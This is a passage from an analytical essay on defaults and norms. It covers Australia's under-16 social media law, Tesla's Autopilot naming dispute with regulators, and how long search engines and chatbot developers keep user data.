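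The share of children who thought that most of their peers used social media fell by 11 points, while actual use of restricted platforms fell by about four points. News coverage and conversations at school could have changed children's impressions of their peers without many accounts closing. Children may also have started talking less about their own use, which would fit the rise in the number of parents who did not know about it.

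These beliefs matter because an account is worth more when friends have one. Cruz's mother, Chantal Condren, said he would not have made his friends on the Gold Coast without social media. Arthur's model of competing technologies works in a similar way. A child who leaves while most friends stay loses a lot, but if enough of them left, the others would have less reason to stay. One teenager in eSafety's survey described the start of such a change, saying they felt they were missing out less because more friends had no social media. Most children have not reached that point, and parents' worry that their own child would be excluded did not fall at all.

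eSafety also asked for the right age to have an account. Children said 13.6 on average, and parents said 15.2 for their own child. The middle answer was 14 among children and 16 among parents. It is tempting to conclude that children are still attached to the old limit while parents have adopted the new one. But eSafety did not ask this question before the law took effect, so nobody can tell whether either answer has changed. Children of 10 to 15 also have an obvious reason to name an age that they have reached or soon will.

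Many parents probably formed their views before the law. Support for the restrictions among parents was 68.6 per cent before they began and 68.1 per cent three months later. The law may have given supportive parents a rule to cite, but it does not seem to have changed many opponents' minds.

The meaning of 13 also took far longer than three months to settle. When boyd and colleagues ran their survey, COPPA had been in force for eleven years. If a new norm forms around 16, it will probably appear first among children who have never had an account. In an early sign of this, eSafety found that the fall in pressure to conform was clearest among parents of children aged 10 to 12. Anika Wells, the communications minister, told Swan and Gossling that in three years Australia would have a generation who reach 16 without ever having had an account. The five children in every hundred who got an account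 after the law took effect are evidence against her prediction.

### Why three months is too early for a verdict

The survey's main limitation is that the platforms had barely applied the policy when it was conducted. If half of the remaining account holders had never faced an age check, their behaviour cannot show the effect of age checks. A commentary in the *BMJ*, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, said that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". The results are therefore useful for judging enforcement but give very little evidence on whether 16 is a better limit than 13.

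For the same reason, the survey cannot show whether the law helps or harms children. eSafety found little change in wellbeing or in time spent on offline activities, and 65.4 per cent of children said that the restrictions had not affected them. One would expect this if most of them had kept their accounts. But the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, which could be because of the law or because the children had got older.

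However, the policy's newness becomes a weaker explanation for poor results as time passes. The Max Planck team surveyed 792 teenagers in June 2026 and still found no impact. According to Stanciuc, data published in August showed that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point. eSafety planned further surveys after six, twelve and twenty-four months. If the platforms introduce serious age checks and just as many teenagers still have accounts, the case against the policy will be much stronger.

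### Enforcement and other countries

eSafety named five services in its first compliance update in March 2026: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms had encouraged users to attempt an age check even though they had already declared themselves under 16. Some also let children repeat the same check until it returned an age of 16 or more.

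By June no platform had paid a fine. eSafety cannot impose one itself. It has to prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which means showing what the company could have done, what it would have cost and how well it would have worked. Proving that children are still on the platform is not enough. Inman Grant told Swan and Gossling that the law gave her "very thin scaffolding".

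The government responded by announcing it would double the maximum penalty, from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, and let eSafety demand evidence from the platforms and from other companies such as app stores (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). On 20 October Wells said the commissioner was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services, though the commissioner had not yet filed one. In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law itself, from Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Both argue that the law restricts political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects.

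Meta wants app stores or operating systems to establish a user's age once and pass it to every app. This resembles the proposal to let people answer a cookie question once in their browser. Meta's plan would move much of the cost and responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google. Google announced age assurance for its Play store in July 2026. A shared signal would make checks more consistent, but one error could give every app the wrong age for a child.

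Other governments began to follow before any of this was settled. By June 2026, Canada had introduced a bill, New Zealand had one modelled on the Australian law, and Greece was restricting under-15s. The European Commission was considering a proposal, and Britain was weighing a ban against limits on addictive features like endless scrolling. Wells counted more than a dozen countries with plans. But the Trump administration treats foreign regulation of American technology companies as an unfair trade barrier.

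The number of countries that set a higher age could matter more than the size of any fine. The American limit of 13 spread because companies found it easiest to apply one age everywhere. Australia is a much smaller market, so a platform can treat 16 as a local exception and keep 13 elsewhere. Dan Svantesson, a law professor at Bond University, expects compliance to make more business sense as other countries adopt similar rules. Inman Grant thinks the platforms do not want the Australian experiment to succeed "because then this will become the norm for them".

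## When a product name sets expectations: Tesla's Autopilot

A product's name can mislead people, much as the age limit of 13 misled parents who took it for a safety rating. Someone who hears that a car has "Autopilot" forms an idea of what the car can do before reading anything about it, and keeps that idea until a warning, the manual or a frightening moment on the motorway corrects it.

A product name acts as a default because buyers believe what it suggests unless someone acts to change that belief. Many do not check it against the manual because doing so takes effort or does not occur to them, and some trust the manufacturer to have named the product accurately.

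### What the system did and what it required

Tesla introduced the Autopilot name in 2014, and in 2016 it began selling a more expensive package called Full Self-Driving Capability. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic. This is Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car handles both steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. A car does the driving itself only from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 only under certain conditions. Full Self-Driving can do more than Autopilot, but it is also Level 2.

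If a lorry has stopped across the lane and a Level 2 system does not react, the driver has to brake, but a driver who believes that the car will deal with the lorry has no reason to be ready. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit, warns that Level 2 systems still can't handle many fairly common situations. Most of these systems therefore use steering-wheel sensors or a camera to check that the driver is ready.

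### What drivers thought the name allowed

The institute tested how much a system's name alone can suggest to drivers. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, conducted in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, picked at random. They gave the name of each system but not its brand or any other details (AASHTO Journal, *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*). Drivers then judged whether particular behaviours would be safe while the system was running.

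InsideEVs' *IIHS* and Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* give the results for four of the names. The last column comes from The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019).

| Name | Maker | Drivers who thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel | Did the car warn drivers who did so? |
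|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% | Yes |
| ProPILOT Assist | Nissan | 33% | Yes |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% | No |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi and Acura | 21% | Yes |

About 800 people answered for each name (2,005 × 2 ÷ 5), so the margin of error is roughly three and a half points by a standard calculation. The 15-point gap between Autopilot and the next name is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Autopilot also ranked highest for every other behaviour in the survey. Six per cent of drivers thought it safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

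The answers had little to do with what the cars allowed. Far fewer people thought they could take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, even though Super Cruise was the only system that did not warn drivers to put their hands back on.

Tesla objected that the people in the survey were not Tesla owners or experienced users, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*. This objection fairly limits the result, since few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. An owner may have learned within a week that the car warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel. But a name matters most to people without that experience, including buyers in a showroom and anyone who borrows or rents the car.

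Autopilot was already famous in 2018, so some respondents probably thought of Tesla, and of what they had read about its cars, even though the survey hid the brand. The survey cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of that publicity, and an unknown carmaker using the same name might have got a lower figure. Teoh also measured opinions, and some people who call a behaviour safe in a telephone interview would never try it at speed.

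Product names were only one source of the confusion. In a survey for two safety organisations, described by Which? (2019), more than half of British drivers thought they could already buy a car that drives itself.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla's oldest argument is that the name is accurate because it refers to an aircraft's autopilot, which does much of the routine work while a pilot stays in charge. That is how aircraft autopilots work, but pilots train for years and learn exactly what theirs cannot do, while a driver can switch on Tesla's version on the way home from collecting the car. Nearly half of Teoh's respondents did not think the name meant they had to keep hold of the controls.

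Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the worry about Autopilot's name "idiotic". In a 2020 interview quoted in *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech* (Stumpf, 2022), he said that a feature's name does not make new owners instantly trust a car to drive itself.

Tesla could also point to its warnings. The manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, the car reminded drivers to hold the wheel, and the website stated that the features did not make a car autonomous. The institute's president accepted that the manual was clear but said the message had not reached everyone, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019). The warnings in the car were probably the most effective, because drivers could not avoid them. A disclaimer on a website corrects a belief only for those who read it, and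 the product's name on the same page works against it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case over the names, and Tesla added two legal arguments in response. One was that the state's advertising rules violated the US Constitution by restricting speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading". American courts do not protect misleading advertising, so this argument could succeed only if the names did not mislead, which was the point in dispute.

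Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016 without ever objecting, and that the company had relied on this "implicit approval." The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) summarized this as a claim that the DMV had gone so long without acting that its case no longer had legal standing.

The facts partly support Tesla. Two campaign groups, Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked the DMV in writing to investigate the marketing of Autopilot, but the DMV did not open an investigation until May 2021. A company that hears nothing from its regulator for seven years can reasonably conclude that the regulator does not object. But if silence were enough to make a name lawful, a company could gain the right to mislead customers by doing so for long enough before a slow agency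 acted, and the customers would have had no say.

### Germany, a statute and a licence

A German judge ruled against Tesla well before California did. Stumpf reports that in 2020 the judge banned Tesla from advertising its systems in ways that implied the cars could drive themselves or that this was legal on German roads. Germany's transport ministry was still objecting to the name "Full Self-Driving" in October 2026.

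In 2022 California passed a law that bans carmakers from naming or describing a driver-assistance feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. Tesla kept using the name Autopilot in the state for about three more years. The law still had to be enforced, and the DMV already had a case against Tesla under way.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Campaigners ask the DMV to investigate |
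| May 2021 | The DMV opens its investigation |
| July 2022 | The DMV files accusations against Tesla's two licences, to make cars and to sell them |
| November 2023 | The DMV amends the accusations |
| July 2025 | An administrative law judge holds a five-day hearing |
| 20 November 2025 | The judge proposes suspending both licences for 30 days |
| 16 December 2025 | The DMV adopts the findings and softens the penalty |
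| January 2026 | Tesla drops Autopilot in the United States and Canada |
| 17 February 2026 | The DMV announces that Tesla has complied |

The California DMV's case against Tesla began in 2022. KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*, a news report from the time, describes complaints dated 28 July 2022, and Stumpf published one of them that August. The DMV's own announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), dates the accusations to November 2023, but that is the date of the revised version. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* describes the November 2023 document as an amended complaint and gives the case's formal title, which refers to a "First Amended Accusation".

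The judge treated the two names differently. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that she did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but thought a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot did not need their constant attention. She placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguous words whose meaning they can later deny. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false", although Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

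She also rejected Tesla's complaint that a suspension would be "draconian", because she saw no reason to believe the company would otherwise stop. She thought changing the wording would not be a great burden for Tesla, since it had already done so more than once.

The DMV permanently put the penalty against Tesla's factory on hold and gave the company 60 days to avoid the one against its sales. Some reports mention 90 days instead. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* explains that the sales suspension was on hold for 90 days, and that Tesla had 60 of those days to file a statement. The statement had to either confirm that Tesla no longer used "Autopilot" for a system below Level 3 or show that it had improved the system enough to reach Level 3.

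Tesla registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, about 11 per cent of its worldwide deliveries over that time. At that rate, a 30-day suspension would have interrupted the sale of roughly 15,000 cars, though some customers would have waited a month.

Tesla complied but did not accept the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked a court to overturn the decision, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla argued that the DMV had presented no consumer testimony and that the agency's only expert was neither a linguist nor a marketing specialist, as Gear Crushers' *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds* reports. This argument is better than the one about official tolerance because, although the judge considered surveys, nobody had to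 show that a particular buyer had been misled.

That matters because a buyer's belief is hard to prove. In a separate case, Californian customers are suing Tesla over its claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a judge let thousands of them sue together, reasoning that Tesla has no independent dealers and that its Autopilot web page is typically the only written description buyers see (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025)). In October 2026 an appeals court reversed her decision because it could not assume that every buyer had seen the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The lawsuit continues, but for now the customers cannot pursue it as a group. The DMV had an easier task because it only had to show that the advertising was misleading.

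### What changed when the name went

In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada, and new Model 3 and Model Y cars no longer came with Autosteer, the part that keeps the car in its lane. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* points out that the DMV had not required this. Tesla could have kept the feature under another name.

Buyers who want the car to steer now have to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is what Tesla renamed its larger package after the DMV amended its accusations. In February Tesla also stopped selling the package for $8,000 and made it subscription-only, at $99 a month (Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*). The subscription takes almost seven years to cost more than the old purchase price, but buyers who only want Autosteer,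 which used to come with the car, now have to pay $1,188 a year or do without.

The DMV's order is the most likely reason Tesla dropped the name when it did, since the company had defended it for years and gave it up within weeks of the decision. The order explains the loss of the feature less well, because Tesla had already removed Autosteer from the Cybertruck and, late in 2025, from its cheapest models. A company spokesperson reportedly said the aim was to sell more Full Self-Driving packages, which count towards Musk's pay. Neither the order nor that sales goal explains why Tesla also seems to have withdrawn Autopilot in some countries where Full Self-Driving is not available.

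The outcome is strange if the aim was to stop names from misleading people. The judge had found "Autopilot" ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving" false. Tesla dropped "Autopilot" but kept "Full Self-Driving", adding "(Supervised)" to the name, and now directs customers towards that product. The California DMV accepted in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that "(Supervised)" makes the need for a driver clear. But the word contradicts the rest of the name, so a buyer still has to work out which part to believe.

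On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading even with "Supervised" attached, because the driver remains fully responsible for the car. Tesla had already offered, in talks with the minister in September, to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany will in return support approval of the system across the European Union. Tesla also agreed that the car would exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 per cent, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows 50 per cent.

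Tesla therefore gave up a name it still uses in the United States after a few weeks of talks in Europe. It had a strong reason, because it needed the approval to sell the system. Much of the sales pitch stayed the same, however. Lambert found that the German web page was a translation of the American one with the product name replaced, and still ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

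It is unknown whether drivers now understand the system better. The DMV judged Tesla's compliance by its marketing and did not measure what drivers believed. Many people still own cars they bought with Autopilot. Tesla's 2023 recall gives some idea of how many, since it covered 2 million vehicles after the federal road safety regulator concluded that the system did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla responded with a software update, which could reach cars already on the road, but a new name on a website does nothing for an owner who bought the car in 2019. Researchers could repeat the questions in Teoh's survey and compare the answers, although drivers may remember "Autopilot" for years after Tesla has stopped advertising it.

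### Was Autopilot ever a norm?

The name lasted for more than eleven years, but it meets the three markers of hardening poorly.

Rivals mostly did not copy the Autopilot name. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist is the closest, and it also had the second-highest share of drivers who thought they could let go of the wheel. Audi, Acura and BMW chose names containing "Assist" or "Assistant", which suggest less automation. Campaigners told the DMV that Tesla was the only carmaker to market a Level 2 car as self-driving. The campaigners were not neutral, but the DMV's director also said that other carmakers had resolved the issue.

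There is more evidence that drivers had expectations. They expected a lot from a car with Autopilot, but nothing suggests that they expected every carmaker to use the name. Officials tolerated the name for years, and Tesla tried to claim a legal right to it on that basis. The judge ruled against the company, so the authorities never came to treat the name as accepted.

Dependence was weakest of all, because no group of businesses comparable to the advertising networks needed Tesla's system to be called Autopilot. Tesla has no independent dealers who might have built their sales pitch around the name. Musk once said that the company would be "worth basically zero" without self-driving technology, so its investors had a large stake in that promise. But Tesla could keep making the promise under another name.

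By this test, Autopilot was one company's long-lived default and never became an industry norm. The name's age is weak evidence of how hard it was to change. The DMV took almost three and a half years to go from its first accusations to a decision, and Tesla then dropped the name in about a month. Most of the delay came from the agency and the legal process, and hardly any from the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described.

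## How long companies keep data: from search logs to chatbot conversations

Data retention is harder to correct than a product name. Once Tesla dropped the name Autopilot, new buyers stopped seeing it. A company that shortens its retention period can delete the data it still holds, but it cannot recall data that has leaked or undo what it has already done with the data.

In the summer of 2006 AOL, an American internet company, published three months of searches by about 650,000 users. It had replaced their names with numbers, but reporters still identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia (Chiou and Tucker, 2017, *Search Engines and Data Retention*). If AOL had responded by deleting searches after a week, it would not have helped Arnold, because other people already had copies.

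Training an AI model on someone's data is also hard to reverse. Each conversation may slightly change many of the model's numerical values, so there is no separate record in the model to delete. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data, although models sometimes reproduce personal details they were trained on. A regulator can order a company to destroy the whole model. The FTC has made three companies delete their data and algorithms, but when King and colleagues wrote, it had not done this to any large chatbot developer.

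The retention period also determines how much a leak or a court order can expose. Someone who has ten conversations a day will have about 300 on file under a 30-day limit, and about 18,000 after five years under a five-year limit.

### Search logs and the European regulators

A search log typically records what a person typed, the time, the number in their cookie and their IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Google originally kept this information "for as long as it was useful" (Fleischer and Wong, 2007, *Taking steps to further improve our privacy practices*). In March 2007 it announced its first limit, saying it would anonymise the logs after 18 to 24 months.

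The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, asked Google to justify its retention period for search logs. Google settled on 18 months in June 2007. *How long should Google remember searches?* (Fleischer, 2007) said the company would "firmly reject" any suggestion that a shorter period could meet its needs for security, innovation and fraud prevention. Fifteen months later, Google cut the period for IP addresses to nine months.

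European law set no fixed retention period. Its storage-limitation principle allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a specific purpose, so the dispute was over what search companies needed. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on data protection issues related to search engines* (2008), the regulators saw no basis for keeping the data beyond six months, and said a company that kept them longer would have to show that this was strictly necessary. They also rejected improving the service as a reason to keep identifiable records. A search company may want to know that someone who typed "Woodhouse" then clicked on results for "Wodehouse", but it can learn this without knowing who the person was.

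| Announced | Company | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Google | No fixed limit | 18 to 24 months |
| June 2007 | Google | 18 to 24 months | 18 months |
| September 2008 | Google | 18 months | 9 months (IP addresses) |
| December 2008 | Yahoo | 13 months | 90 days, with exceptions |
| January 2010 | Microsoft | 18 months | 6 months (IP addresses) |
| April 2011 | Yahoo | 90 days | 18 months |

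The regulators thought the early cuts showed that the old retention periods had been longer than necessary. But Google's *Another step to protect user privacy* (2008) credited the company's engineers with finding ways to keep more of the data's usefulness while anonymising it sooner. It also acknowledged that Google was responding to regulators' concerns. Microsoft also cited the Working Party, along with its own business needs and the competition.

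### What nine months meant in practice

The announced periods made the changes look larger than they were. An IP address of the usual kind consists of four numbers, such as 203.0.113.57. After nine months Google deleted only the last number, which left 254 possible addresses. It also kept the cookie number for 18 months, and this could undo much of the anonymisation:

1. In January a user searches for a medical condition, and Google logs the search with the full IP address and cookie number 4821.
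2. In October Google removes the end of the IP address from that entry but keeps the cookie number.
3. In November the same browser searches for a restaurant. The new entry contains cookie number 4821 and a full IP address.
4. Google can now use the cookie number to connect the medical search to a full IP address again.

The regulators raised this problem with Google in May 2010, according to EDRi's *Article 29 WP asks more data protection from search engine operators* (2010). Microsoft deleted the whole IP address after six months but kept some cookie numbers for 18 months. Yahoo had promised to delete full IP addresses after 90 days, but the Article 29 Working Party (2010) complained in a letter that Yahoo had not explained how it disguised user and cookie numbers. The regulators would not accept that any of the three companies complied with European law.

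Europe's data protection authorities could do little as a group, because the Article 29 Working Party was only an advisory body. It asked the FTC to investigate under American law. Google had also denied that European data protection law applied to it, despite having servers and offices in Europe, as the Working Party noted in September 2008.

### Yahoo extends its period to 18 months

Yahoo's 90 days was by far the shortest period of the three, and the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rolls out new data-retention policy* (2008) described search engines as competing on privacy. Microsoft had said a week earlier that it would support an industry standard of six months. According to a press release from the Article 29 Working Party (2009), some search companies asked for a common six-month maximum at a hearing in February 2009 because they feared that rivals who kept data longer would have an unfair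 advantage.

The companies never settled on a common period. In April 2011 Yahoo announced that it would keep search logs for 18 months, five months longer than it had before shortening the period in 2008. Out-Law News' *Yahoo! expands search engine data retention period* reported that the change was meant to bring Yahoo's policy "closer to the competitive norm across the industry". The company also said it needed more data to personalise its services. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the decision a race to the bottom in *Yahoo! Data Retention*.

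The reversal was not complete, because Yahoo still removed full IP addresses after six months, according to an employee quoted in Cannon's *Write-up a hybrid of Do Not Profile and Do Not Cross-Site Track* (2012). But Yahoo had treated its rivals' practice as the norm even after European regulators had argued against it for three years. Google has kept its retention periods in place for even longer. In November 2026, it still removed part of the IP address from its advertising logs after nine months and cookie information after 18 months.

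### Did shorter retention make search worse?

Search companies argued that they needed old logs to give good results. Chiou and Tucker tested this using Yahoo's two changes and Microsoft's change to Bing. They had weekly data on which websites people in the UK visited straight after using a search engine, and they treated a visit to another search page as a sign that the first search had failed.

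The study compared Bing, which had changed its policy, with rival search engines over the same weeks. Suppose repeat searches rose from 10 to 11 per cent of visits at Bing after the change, and from 10 to 10.5 per cent at its rivals. The method would attribute only the extra half a percentage point to Bing's policy, because whatever affected the rivals probably affected Bing too.

Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect from any of the three changes. On average, each search site in the data received 0.85 per cent of the visits that followed a search. In the shortest comparison, the estimated effect of Yahoo's cut to 90 days was a fall of about 0.01 percentage points in that figure, which would mean very slightly better results. But the estimate is imprecise, and by a standard calculation the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.25 points to a rise of 0.22 points, or about a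 quarter of the average.

The dates are a more serious problem. Microsoft announced its change in January 2010 but said it would take 12 to 18 months to implement, and the study followed Bing's traffic for six months at most, so Bing may not have deleted any data early during that time. Yahoo's increase to 18 months did not take effect until July 2011, and the company would then have needed more than a year to build up 18 months of logs. Yahoo's 2008 cut is therefore the most useful test, but the study used Google as the comparison company with no policy change, although Google had announced its own cut three months earlier.

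The study is therefore decent evidence that Yahoo's cut did not cause a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that old data has no value. It did not test fraud prevention and could not test a large cut by the market leader. Tucker had received Google funding for other research, and the conclusion that old data gives a search engine little advantage suits a dominant company facing competition cases. The two researchers received no funding for this study.

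### Automatic deletion for new accounts

Google also keeps a history of searches and other activity in each user's account, separately from its server logs. Before 2019, this history stayed until the user deleted it. Google then let people set it to delete automatically after three or 18 months, and in June 2020 it made automatic deletion the default. According to Google's *Keeping your private information private*, the company would delete web and app activity from new accounts after 18 months and YouTube history after 36. Location history, which is off by default, would also have an 18-month limit for anyone turning it on for the first time.

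Existing users with these histories turned on kept their old setting. Google sent them reminders, but they had to turn on deletion themselves, according to an update to Consumer Reports' *Google Offers Auto-Delete for Location History and Activity Data* (2019). Someone who opened an account in 2010 and ignored the reminders would still have ten years of searches on file, while someone who joined in July 2020 would never have more than 18 months' worth.

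One reasonable argument for leaving old accounts alone is that some people use their history to find places they visited years ago, and Google could not restore any history it deleted by mistake. But Google could have announced a deletion date well in advance and let people opt out. About a third of users in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues seemed never to think about their default, and reminders are a weak remedy for that.

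### Anthropic's change in 2025

Chatbot conversations can reveal more than searches because people explain their circumstances. Someone who might search for the name of an illness may tell a chatbot how they caught it. Until September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trained its models on consumers' conversations only if those consumers had explicitly agreed. Its main competitors were already training on such conversations by default.

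On 28 August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users to allow training on their chats, with the switch already set to on. If they left it on, the company could keep new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days, which remained the period for users who turned it off. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide. After that, they had to make a choice to continue using Claude. Business, government and education services were exempt.

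Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and help it detect scams and abuse. heise's *Opt-out required* reports a further reason: models take 18 to 24 months to develop and behave more predictably if the data stays consistent over time. This explains why 30 days would be too short, but it is a weaker explanation for five years, which is two and a half times the longest development cycle Anthropic mentioned.

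Critics objected mainly to the preset switch. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out and linked it to wider concerns about user control. Anthropic did ask every existing user, which is better than hiding the setting in a menu. But people who accepted the new terms without touching the switch also agreed to let Anthropic train on their data and store it for five years, so the choice was not quite an active one.

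The design resembles the pre-ticked box that the EU's highest court refused to accept as consent to cookies. That ruling does not settle whether the preset switch is lawful, because Anthropic cited its "legitimate interest" rather than consent. European law allows companies to process personal data on this ground without consent, unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. King and colleagues found that every chatbot developer whose policy mentioned the GDPR relied on the same ground.

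Turning off the training setting affects only future training. Suppose a user leaves it on in October 2025, Anthropic trains a model on her chats in February, and she turns it off in March. Anthropic will not use those chats for future training, but the February model has already been trained on them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* confirms that turning off the setting does not remove data from models already trained or from training already in progress.

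According to the same page, Anthropic can keep chats that its systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years, and the scores those systems produce for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years, down from ten in a 2024 version of its policy. The 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, and the page gives no deadline for removing undeleted chats from the user's history.

### What the other companies do

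King and colleagues used 28 privacy policies, help pages and similar documents to compare six American developers. Most of the documents dated from May 2025, and some may have changed since, but the researchers included Anthropic's new terms.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to refuse | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably | Not specified | Yes |
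| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Their table lists a way to refuse for Google, but elsewhere they write that Google did not offer a clear one. A "no" in the last column means that a company deletes most chats at some point, but all six companies seemed to keep some indefinitely, mainly to investigate misuse or check quality.

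Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, the same as search history, and let users change this to three or 36 months. If a human reviewer had read a chat, Google separated it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Meta promised only that it would keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its interests. Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training, and that it did not train on users' uploaded files or on data from signed-in users under 18.

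OpenAI labelled its switch for training on users' data "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues argue that this wording makes people feel guilty about refusing. Developers generally leave businesses' data out of training unless the businesses opt in. The researchers call this a two-tier system, in which ordinary users have to ask for the privacy that paying organisations get by default.

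### A court order to keep deleted chats

An OpenAI user could delete a chat and expect it to disappear from the company's systems within 30 days. In May 2025 a US court suspended that arrangement because The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted it to keep possible evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025).

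OpenAI had to store the chatbot's output even if a user had deleted it. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid versions and many companies that built products on OpenAI's models, but not the versions for large companies and universities. It also had no effect on business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their data.

OpenAI appealed the order. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, a statement on the company's website, Lightcap (2025) wrote that indefinite retention broke "industry norms" and the company's own policies. This was a selective description of the industry, since OpenAI itself kept chats indefinitely unless users deleted them. The order overrode the company's narrower promise to remove a chat after a user asked it to.

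The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between OpenAI and the news publishers that the court approved in October. But OpenAI still had to keep data it had already stored, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). If someone in Ohio deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI could therefore still have it months after the order ended, but the company no longer had to keep a similar chat from France. The document gives no reason for the exception, but the likely one is stricter European privacy law.

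OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data and that it would not automatically go to the publishers. In November 2025, however, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reported that the newspaper was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations. European regulators had warned Google about the same risk in 2008, when the media company Viacom used a lawsuit to seek access to Google's logs. A short retention period gives less protection than it seems to, because a court can extend it after people have relied on it.

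### Is there a common norm?

The companies have converged more on whether to train on chats than on how long to keep them. Training by default meets the first marker of a norm, copying, since Anthropic dropped its different policy and adopted the same default as the rest. There is less evidence that users expect it. King and colleagues doubt that people understand what they are agreeing to, and business customers get the opposite default. Fewer businesses also depend on this default than depended on third-party cookies, because it mainly benefits the company that collects the chats. A developer could stop training on new chats without breaking its existing models.

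Retention periods range from 30 days to no limit. The closest to a shared period is the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic each allow themselves to remove a chat after a user deletes it. Google says that deletion from its systems generally takes about two months and that backups can last for six months. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also required that prompts and answers from its most capable class of models be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them, so that it can review them for misuse.

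### What storage-limitation law has achieved

European pressure helped shorten retention periods for search logs and made companies explain why they kept the logs. It did not make six months the standard or stop Yahoo from reversing its cut. The law set no fixed limit, which weakened the regulators' position because each company could describe a purpose that needed more time.

AI training makes it easier to justify keeping data, because a developer can always say that more conversations would improve the next model. The Working Party's 2008 opinion gives regulators some grounds for objecting. The Working Party rejected the general aim of improving a service as a reason for keeping identifiable data, and said companies could not justify collecting data by citing future services they had not yet decided on. But the opinion addressed search engines under an older law, and Anthropic says it removes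 identifying details from the chats it keeps for training.

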